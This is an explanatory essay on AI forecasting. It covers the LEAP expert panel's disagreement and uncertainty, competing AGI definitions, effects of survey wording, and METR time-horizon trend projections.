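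The experts disagreed about whether the number of US white-collar jobs would rise or fall. The median expert expected it to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that the recent trend would give. A quarter expected a fall of 4% or more, while another quarter expected growth of at least 5%. Some of this disagreement may have nothing to do with AI, because Murphy and colleagues asked how many jobs there would be, not how many AI would create or destroy. Someone who expected a recession could give a low number without expecting AI to affect jobs.

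### Separating doubt from disagreement

To compare the two sources of spread, Murphy and colleagues first combine the whole panel into one distribution. This is like choosing an expert at random and then drawing an outcome at random from the range she considers possible. Outcomes drawn this way vary because experts differ and because each of them is unsure.

The usual measure of such variation is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean and also the square of the standard deviation. A standard result in probability theory, the law of total variance, splits it exactly in two:

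Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first term is within-expert uncertainty, and the second is between-expert disagreement.

Suppose two experts forecast a benchmark score. One forecast has a mean of 50 and the other a mean of 70, and each has a standard deviation of 10. Each forecast's variance is therefore 100, so the average variance is also 100. The two means are each 10 points from their midpoint of 60, so the variance of the means is 100 as well. The total variance is 200, and disagreement accounts for half of it.

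Suppose the means were 40 and 80 instead, with each expert as unsure as before. Each mean would be 20 points from the midpoint, so the variance from disagreement would be 400. The total variance would rise to 500, and disagreement would account for 80% of it. Doubling the distance between the experts quadruples the variance from disagreement because variance uses squared distances.

Across all the LEAP questions that asked for a range, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within experts and 51% from disagreement between them. So about half the variance would remain if every expert held the same central view. One expert's range also can't summarize what the profession thinks, even if that expert is careful about her own uncertainty.

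The percentages show how the variance divides between disagreement among experts and each expert's own uncertainty, but not how large either is. Two experts with means of 59 and 61 and standard deviations of 1 would also produce an even split, although they would agree about almost everything. For AI use at work in 2030, both are large. The combined forecasts had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 47% of the variance came from disagreement. This implies a standard deviation of about 15 points between the experts' means and about 16 points within a typical expert's own forecast, on a question where the median answer was 18%.

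The share of variance that comes from disagreement can also change with the forecast date. On AI use at work, it was 35% for 2025 but 47% for 2030. Individual experts were less certain about 2030 than about 2025, but the differences between their central forecasts grew even more. On AI-discovered drugs, by contrast, the share fell from 59% for 2027 and 2030 to 52% for 2040.

These calculations require a good deal of guesswork about what each expert believes, because a panelist gives only three numbers and half of her probability lies outside the range they span. Murphy and colleagues fill in the rest by fitting a smooth curve to her answers, choosing the one whose percentiles come closest to the three she gave. They use a beta distribution when the quantity has both a minimum and a maximum, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution when it has only a minimum, as an investment total does.

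The risk is in the tails, the unlikely outcomes at either end, because the panelist has said nothing about them and they strongly affect the variance. In the example with means of 50 and 70, suppose both experts thought extreme scores were more likely than the fitted curves imply, so that their true standard deviations were 15. Each expert's variance would rise to 225, and disagreement would drop from 50% of the total variance to 31%, even though neither central forecast had changed. The curves also fit some opinions badly. An expert who expects AI either to stall or to take off, with little chance of anything in between, needs a curve with two peaks, and these curves can't have two separate peaks in the middle of the range.

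Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails, so they also report the raw ranges shown in the table. These ranges support the main finding without any fitted curves, since experts' central forecasts vary by about as much as the width of a typical expert's own range. The result can safely be read as "roughly half and half", because the difference between 49% and 51% is far too small to be meaningful.

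Overconfidence could also affect the split, because experts who give ranges that are too narrow understate their own uncertainty, which makes disagreement a larger share of the variation. Among the panel's members of the public, uncertainty within individuals explained only 37% of the variation in forecasts. This could mean that they really disagree more or that their ranges are too narrow. Researchers can tell these apart only when enough questions resolve to show how often the outcomes fall inside people's ranges.

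### Profession explains very little

The expert groups, which included economists and AI company employees, seldom differed significantly in their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more progress. Of the 408 comparisons (six pairs for each forecast), 32, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

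If the groups were identical, about 20 comparisons would pass that test by chance. Thirty-two passed, but the comparisons aren't independent. Someone who gives a high forecast for 2027 will usually give a high one for 2030 too, so one unusual group can produce several significant results. Murphy and colleagues consider the total close to what chance would produce. They also note that the groups are small, which makes real differences harder to detect. The evidence rules out a large, consistent gap between economists and engineers, but not a modest one.

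Most of the disagreement is therefore among experts in the same field. Knowing whether a forecaster is an economist or a computer scientist would tell a policymaker little about whether the forecast is high or low, and a second economist might give a very different forecast from the first.

Superforecasters differed from the experts somewhat more. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. They expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Some differences were large. For example, the median superforecaster expected self-driving vehicles to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. AI-discovered drugs were the exception to this skepticism. Superforecasters expected them to bring in 45% of new-drug revenue in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

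The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%. Knowing about AI therefore seems to raise people's forecasts on average, but whether they are economists or engineers makes little difference.

### The gap with the heads of AI companies

The gap between the panel and the people who run the leading labs is much larger. Murphy and colleagues collected the lab leaders' public statements. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. In August 2025, he expected something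 that could reasonably be called AGI in five to ten years, possibly toward the lower end.

Murphy and colleagues summarize these views as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, although Hassabis's range starts in 2030. Even the latest date in his range is well before 2050, the date by which the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey gave AGI a 50% chance. The definitions differ, so the gap in years is approximate.

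Other questions show the same pattern. In 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this figure isn't a plain probability because of how the question was worded. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the panel's median forecast was a slight increase in white-collar jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's 25% estimate for human extinction within the next few decades with the experts' 2% estimate for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

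Part of the gap exists because memorable remarks by four lab leaders are being compared with the median answer of a panel of hundreds. Some panelists gave answers much closer to the lab leaders' views than the median was, and a quarter of the panel gave the rapid scenario at least a 30% chance.

Selection probably explains more. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away is unlikely to spend a career running a company trying to build it, so the heads of such companies would tend to give early dates even if they had no special knowledge. Selection may also have made the panel's forecasts slower, because so few lab employees answered. When Murphy and colleagues doubled those employees' weight, from 8% to 16% of the expert sample, the medians hardly moved. This doesn't rule out the effect, because a median wouldn't move far even if all of that 16% gave very fast forecasts.

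Skeptics usually point to incentives as the explanation. Lab leaders need investors and staff, and both are easier to attract if AGI seems close. Several panelists made this argument, and one called Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months "a fantastic dud". The panel itself is only partly free of such distortions, though Murphy and colleagues present it as free of them. Of its 76 industry members, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Academics also have reputations to protect, and a professor who has spent years calling AI overhyped might find it awkward to forecast AGI by 2030.

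In Todd's comparison, lab leaders' predictions were only slightly too optimistic, whereas they should have been far too optimistic if they were mainly sales talk. He estimates that someone would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Incentives also explain Amodei's extinction estimate poorly, although a cynic could reply that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

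Lab leaders may also know more. They see models before release and know how much computing power their companies have ordered. The panelists who believed Hassabis when he said that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem were nearer the truth about AI and mathematics than those who dismissed it as corporate talk. But if inside information were the main cause, employees' forecasts should reflect it too, and the panel's industry members forecast much like everyone else. However, only about a quarter of them work at those five companies, so the group's average could easily hide a real difference among lab staff.

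Lab leaders' inside information, such as unreleased models and chip orders, should help them most in predicting the next year or two, and their record over that period is good. It helps them much less in predicting whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2050, and Musk's date for AGI has already passed. Panel members should probably have taken the labs' short-term predictions more seriously, but the labs' AGI dates probably reflect who chooses to run such companies at least as much as what those people know.

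### What fast and slow forecasters wrote

LEAP's participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys, and experts wrote more than 460,000 of them. People sometimes choose a number by feel and justify it afterward, so a written explanation isn't always the real reason for a forecast. Even so, the explanations show that experts who disagreed often started from the same facts.

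The clearest example is FrontierMath. Scores on a benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few unsolved problems remain. One fast forecaster used this shape to argue that gains would speed up as scores approached 50%. Slow forecasters used it to argue that the quickest gains were over and the flat part was near. Both accepted the curve but disagreed about where AI was on it. The best score was 19%, so the flat part could only have been near if something stopped AI well short of a perfect score. Many slow forecasters expected this because they doubted that giving models more computing time to work on each answer could overcome basic limits in their design. The later score of 94% suggests that they set those limits too low.

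Experts also disagreed about the recent past. One wrote that nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress in the next five years. Another thought that "the last three years of progress have been qualitatively immense". Experts who expected fast progress often added that AI would begin to improve AI, speeding up progress further. Those who expected slow progress argued that energy and good training data would run short first, or that the more ambitious scenarios would need a new kind of system.

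On questions that weren't about benchmarks, fast forecasters tended to extend a trend, while slow ones named a particular obstacle. On self-driving vehicles, one expert pointed out that Waymo was more than doubling every year and argued that more cars would collect more data, which would make the cars safer and lead to still more of them. A skeptic replied that the technology has to be tuned region by region, sometimes down to individual intersections, so success in Phoenix is weak evidence of success in Boston. On electricity, fast forecasters cited the enormous spending plans AI companies had announced. Slow ones listed permits, cooling water and transmission lines, and some expected developers to build their data centers abroad, where the power wouldn't count toward the US total.

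The drug forecasts depended on which part of drug development experts thought AI would speed up. Optimists wrote that AI shortens the cycle of designing, making and testing a molecule, and that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. Pessimists accepted the Phase I results but said the early candidates had done only about as well as other drugs in Phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works. They added that approval typically takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III. An expert could accept the optimists' claims about chemistry and still give a low number for 2030, because the long wait for trials and approval comes after the chemistry. By 2040, today's discoveries would have had time to reach the market.

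One panelist generalized this kind of objection, arguing that when most of an economy speeds up, the parts that don't speed up hold back the rest more than before, just as a blocked Suez Canal would cost more if world shipping grew. The panelist wrote that there may be thousands of such bottlenecks, and that many will become visible only once AI has accelerated the work around them. On this view, change will be slow even if AI is very capable. The argument is hard to disprove in advance because it relies on obstacles that nobody has found yet.

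One expert described being torn between thinking that AI was overhyped and running out of data and thinking that people were clinging to the belief that only living things can be intelligent. In the variance calculation, an expert like this adds mostly to within-expert uncertainty, while two experts who each held a different one of these views would add mostly to disagreement.

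## How definitions and question wording change the answer

LEAP's members answer the same questions, but in most public arguments about AI timelines, people compare answers to different questions. A change in wording can shift a forecast date by decades.

### What counts as AGI

Neither Landay, in Lynch's collection, nor the State of AI Report defined AGI, and the deadline of "AGI 2027" is also unclear. If the report's editors publish their grades in October as usual, they will have to judge the prediction with more than two months of the year left. In the glossary of the previous edition, Benaich (2025) had noted that AGI has no agreed definition and had offered a loose one (*2025年人工智能现状报告*, a Chinese website's copy of that edition).

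The Forecasting Research Institute's much more exact test for LEAP requires a commercially available AI system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The standard is human performance in 2025, so professionals who improve by using AI don't raise it.

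The word "every" makes this test hard to pass. A system that beat top lawyers, accountants and programmers at everything, but reached the required standard on only 80% of a psychotherapist's tasks, would fail. So would a system that could do all the work at six times the human price. A footnote to the institute's summary gives a different test from the one the panel forecast. It requires AI to exceed "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a field is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks allows AI to do badly in a few occupations.

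Researchers have used different thresholds for advanced AI. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents predicted when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewers at the research organization RAND mainly use AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

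| Source | Whom AI must match or beat | How much work | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landay | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| State of AI Report, "AGI 2027" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| LEAP, 2026 | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Five times human labor |
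| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Median paid worker | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Included | Not stated |
| Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Included | Cheaper than human workers |
| RAND's review | Human level | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Not stated |

Suppose that in 2030 an AI system does the desk work of every profession better than a typical employee and at a third of the cost, but no robot can wire a house. RAND's reviewers could reasonably call that AGI. It wouldn't qualify under Grace and colleagues' definition, which includes physical tasks such as wiring. The wiring wouldn't matter under LEAP's definition, and the answer would depend on how the system compared with the top tenth of each profession. Two forecasters who both expect this world could therefore give dates many years apart.

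Some forecasts that readers compare with AGI dates are about something narrower. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That could happen well before AI outperforms professionals in every other office job, so part of the gap between their dates and LEAP's comes from forecasting different milestones.

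### A date with a condition attached

LEAP's AGI question had two parts. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. Panelists then assumed that this would happen and gave the years by which it would have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having happened. The median expert's years were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The median superforecaster also gave a probability of 80%, but a slightly earlier year, 2047, for the 50% chance.

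The median of 2050 is conditional on the panel recognizing AGI by 2100, so it is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. An expert who thinks there is an 80% chance that the panel will recognize AGI by 2100, and who puts half of those cases before 2050, gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050. If she puts a quarter of those cases before 2039 and three quarters before 2065, she gives it a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065.

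Suppose an expert holds the panel's median view on both questions. She gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Her overall probability reaches 50% when her conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. If her conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, her unconditional median is 2057 or 2058. The real panel's unconditional median could be somewhat different, since people who doubt that AGI will ever arrive may also give unusual dates.

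When a question asks for a date on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, a skeptic can give an earlier date than someone who thinks AGI is very likely. Suppose Ann gives AGI a 30% chance this century, with a conditional median of 2040, and Ben gives it a 95% chance, with a conditional median of 2050. Ann's date is ten years earlier, yet Ben thinks there is a 47.5% chance of AGI by 2050. Ann never goes above 30% for any year before 2100, so her unconditional median does not fall within this century.

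### All tasks and all occupations

Grace and colleagues found a much larger effect of wording in October 2023, when they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. One group of 1,714 respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined as the point when machines can do every task. A total of 774 respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

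Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Yet the researchers' forecasts for these two milestones were 69 years apart, and the gap was wider in the two earlier surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
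| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are the years in which the average forecast reached a 50% probability, not the middle respondent's answers. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The gap first appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers whose combined forecast put full automation 122 years away.

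Differences between the groups answering each question can't explain a gap this large. AI Impacts, the research organization that runs the survey, assigned questions to respondents at random, according to its *FAQ*. The organizers had also tested the wording by having people think aloud as they answered.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but their 2024 preprint lists several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That makes 2047 a conditional date too, but the instruction could explain a gap of decades only if respondents thought a disaster was very likely. Respondents who forecast full automation had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about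 a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem harder.

Another possibility is that "occupation" made respondents think of physical work more than "task" did. The survey's other answers give this only weak support. When respondents named a job that would be automated late, the most common categories were computing and mathematics, then science, then healthcare. Respondents who forecast when AI could wire a new home put it 17 years away, sooner than high-level machine intelligence.

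Finally, respondents may have pictured employers actually replacing everyone, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. This is plausible because specialists have made the same mistake. RAND's reviewers, who drafted most of their text with language models, describe full automation of labor in their summary as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. In the journal version of October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues no longer list physical work or adoption as separate explanations. They say only that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers do, or that other differences between the questions mattered.

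Even with an identical definition, forecasts differed greatly depending on the form of the answer. Half the respondents received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and filled in the number of years until each. The others received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecast for a 50% chance was 17 years away among people who filled in years and 34 years away among those who filled in probabilities. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The much-quoted date of 2047 therefore combines about 2040 from the first group with about 2057 from the second.

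These surveys are better evidence of how opinion changes than of when AI will reach a given level. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical since 2016, so any misreadings are probably similar from year to year. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The two dates are hard to reconcile, but both moved in the same direction.

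AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the newer 2024 survey, and its full title includes the phrase "sooner than we thought". The dates of 2047 and 2116 are now more useful for showing how wording affects answers than for summarizing what AI researchers believe.

Agreeing on definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. RAND's reviewers conclude that people in the same organization, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different views about when AGI will arrive. LEAP's results support this conclusion, since about half the variation in its forecasts came from differences between experts answering the same question. Researchers may not realize how far apart they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, and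 only 10% said "a lot", though individual forecasts varied widely.

### Forecasting a vote

Wording caused a different problem in LEAP's first survey, where the researchers later misreported a question they had written. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can plan and book a family vacation and complete about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finishes years of research in days or weeks.

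Panelists then forecast what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the results, originally described the 23% figure as "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

An expert's forecast of the share of panelists who will choose a scenario is not a probability. If she is 90% sure that 60% of panelists will choose the moderate scenario, her answer should be about 60%, which doesn't show how sure she is. A colleague who also expects 60% but is much less sure could give the same answer. Yarrow Bouchard, who raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared it to an election forecast, where a predicted 55% of the vote could mean a 70% or a 90% chance of winning.

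A pseudonymous writer on the same forum, titotal, found that the report had mixed up three quantities. Panelists had forecast the share of votes for "rapid", but a footnote described their answers as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text presented them as the probability of rapid progress.

For one person, those quantities can be far apart. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

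0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = about 36%

Now suppose she expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The average share she expects is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = about 35%

According to titotal, the institute scores this question by squared error, which makes the average her best answer. If it scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. With the same belief about AI, she could therefore answer 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

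A panel member's forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" is certain to match her probability of rapid progress only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. If her probability is 23%, she would then expect a 23% chance that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does, for an average share of 23%. Few members can have expected such unanimity from a panel that disagrees this much.

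Probably few panelists did these calculations. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what they were forecasting. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the report and the announcement. Both now describe the average expert's answer as a forecast that 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but we don't know how each respondent interpreted it. Some probably gave a vote share and others a probability, so the 23% figure is weak evidence about either. The question was one of 18, and Ezra Karger of the institute argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. But few of the other questions were about AI progress in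 general, and readers were especially likely to quote this one.

Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, though that question had stricter conditions. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no separate option, and its label may have made a fairly ambitious future seem like the minimum. A report co-author replied that "best match" covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Reading "best match" that way makes the question answerable, but the label may still have influenced the answers.

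The institute still had good reasons to ask about other people's judgments. Without a vote to score forecasts against, it couldn't reward accuracy or identify good forecasters. Karger gave the example of Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens, so his own verdict is useless. But Bob may still predict his colleagues' verdict well. A commenter on titotal's post added that people sometimes answer more honestly about others than about themselves.

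titotal's answer was that one number can't separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggested that panelists first give their own probability for each scenario and then answer one or two scorable questions about how the panel will vote. That seems the better design, even though the first answer would have no official resolution, because policymakers mostly want to know what the experts themselves expect.

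The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion over vote shares because panelists gave the probability of a single event, that more than half of them would agree AGI had arrived. But their answers still combine a belief about when AGI will arrive with a belief about how long the panel will take to agree that it has. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2040 but expects her colleagues to argue about it for five years should answer 2045.

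### Rewriting a vague prediction

The institute included a well-specified short-term question in the same 2026 survey. It used a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Panelists forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any system would achieve by the end of 2026, starting from a figure of 1.5 hours as of 20 April. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because the question specified the measure, starting figure and deadline, anyone could see that this result was already close to the median forecast for the end of December.

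Landay's "no AGI this year" needs more work, because no organization publishes a measure of AGI. A version for 2027 could borrow LEAP's definition and its panel:

> What is the probability that, by 31 December 2027, a company will have on general sale an AI system that meets the following standard? The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The answer is yes if more than half of the LEAP experts who respond to a January 2028 survey agree that such a system was on sale by the deadline, and no otherwise. The question is void if fewer than 100 experts respond.

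"On general sale" excludes a preview that only selected customers can use, which forecasters might otherwise argue about. The January survey gives panelists time to consider a system released in late December, and the minimum number of responses prevents a handful of people from deciding the result. Following titotal's advice, forecasters would also give their own probability that a system will pass the test, whatever the panel decides. A large difference between their two answers would show that they distrust the panel.

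Landay may have meant a machine that learns as flexibly as a person, which the rewritten question doesn't capture, because a system could pass LEAP's test without learning that way. In that case, he would have to propose a different test, and readers would learn from it what he thinks current AI lacks.

Landay and Benaich could then each give a probability. If Landay said 1% and Benaich said 5%, they would nearly agree, even though one had published "no AGI" and the other "AGI 2027". Such near-agreement is quite possible, since Benaich's firm, Air Street Capital, favors long shots. If Benaich said 60%, they would substantially disagree, and could discuss which occupations he expects AI to master by the end of the year and why Landay doubts it.

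## How experts project a capability one year ahead

If someone has been measuring a capability for a few years, the obvious way to forecast it is to extend the trend. The forecaster chooses a measure, takes its latest value and estimates how fast it has been growing. She then decides whether that growth will continue and allows for what anyone will have tested and published by the question's deadline. Two people can follow these steps with the same public data and reach forecasts that differ by a factor of five.

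### Choosing a measure

Benchmark scores are the most familiar measure, but they are hard to project because a percentage can't exceed 100%. A score that rises from 50% to 80% in one year can't rise by another 30 points in the next. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, a measure of task length that has no such ceiling.

To calculate a horizon, METR first times people on the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two attempts take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), so a slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human time,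 it uses an estimate. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and an experienced member of the team might need much less.

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. Each AI system attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

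P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because a task with t = h gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, but the gap can be much wider. In March, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

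Forecasts of the two horizons can therefore look further apart than they are. For the end of 2026, LEAP's median expert forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours, while Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours. On Opus 4.6's curve, a 50% horizon of 24 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours, so the LEAP forecast, made three months after Cotra's, was higher.

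OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system has an even chance at every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the system can work alone for two hours.

The curve also shows why percentage scores can flatten while horizons keep growing. If a benchmark consists entirely of eight-hour tasks, a system with a β of 0.6 and a horizon of eight hours scores 50%. As its horizon doubles four times at a steady rate, its score rises to 60%, 70%, 78% and 84%. Someone watching only the score might conclude that progress was slowing, even though the horizon has grown sixteenfold. The measured horizon can keep growing as long as METR can find longer tasks to test.

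In one of her January forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra extended a straight-line trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks. The index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she forecast 169 for the end of 2026. She calculated that this implied about 85% on FrontierMath, but thought 80% more likely because progress would probably slow near the ceiling. The 94% that Todd reports for September is higher than both. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no even scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree does for temperature, so neither a straight line nor a curve on a measure like this shows the true shape of progress.

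### The starting value and the growth rate

If a horizon doubles at regular intervals, the projection is:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the latest horizon, t is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published two weeks later with a revised set of tasks, gives three doubling times, depending on the year the trend line starts.

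| Trend since | METR's doubling time | Rounded value of d | Growth in 12 months | Projection from 4 h 49 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 4 months | 8 times | 39 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 3 months | 16 times | 77 hours |

All three windows are defensible. The longest includes the most models, so one unusual release affects it least. The shortest is the best guide if the growth rate changed in 2024, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* suggested that growth might have sped up that year. But short windows are noisy. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. It concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than it had been, "but not much faster".

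Cotra extended the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 because growth might have accelerated. That implies a doubling time of about five months. Her 20th percentile, 15 hours, is close to the seven-month projection. Her 80th, about 40 hours, is close to the four-month projection, so she gave only about a one-in-five chance to anything faster than a doubling every four months. She had some reason for caution, since her forecasts in the AI Digest survey for 2025 had been too high on nearly every benchmark.

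Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative". Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR had estimated the new model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. That release alone accounted for more than half of the doublings she had forecast for the year.

She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and on Planned Obsolescence she gave other reasons for revising her forecast that don't depend on it. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and it solved four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler outside the tests. These projects would take one person weeks or months, though the agents' work had flaws. She no longer found it plausible that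 agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. Going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months, so her revision mostly consisted of replacing the starting value and adopting the recent growth rate.

She was right to distrust the exact starting value. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even a time horizon that doubled every four months would take more than a year to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. The revised test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

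Occasional failures on very easy tasks also distort the fitted curve. The curve becomes shallower to allow for them, which moves its 50% point toward longer tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, although they stayed within the confidence intervals.

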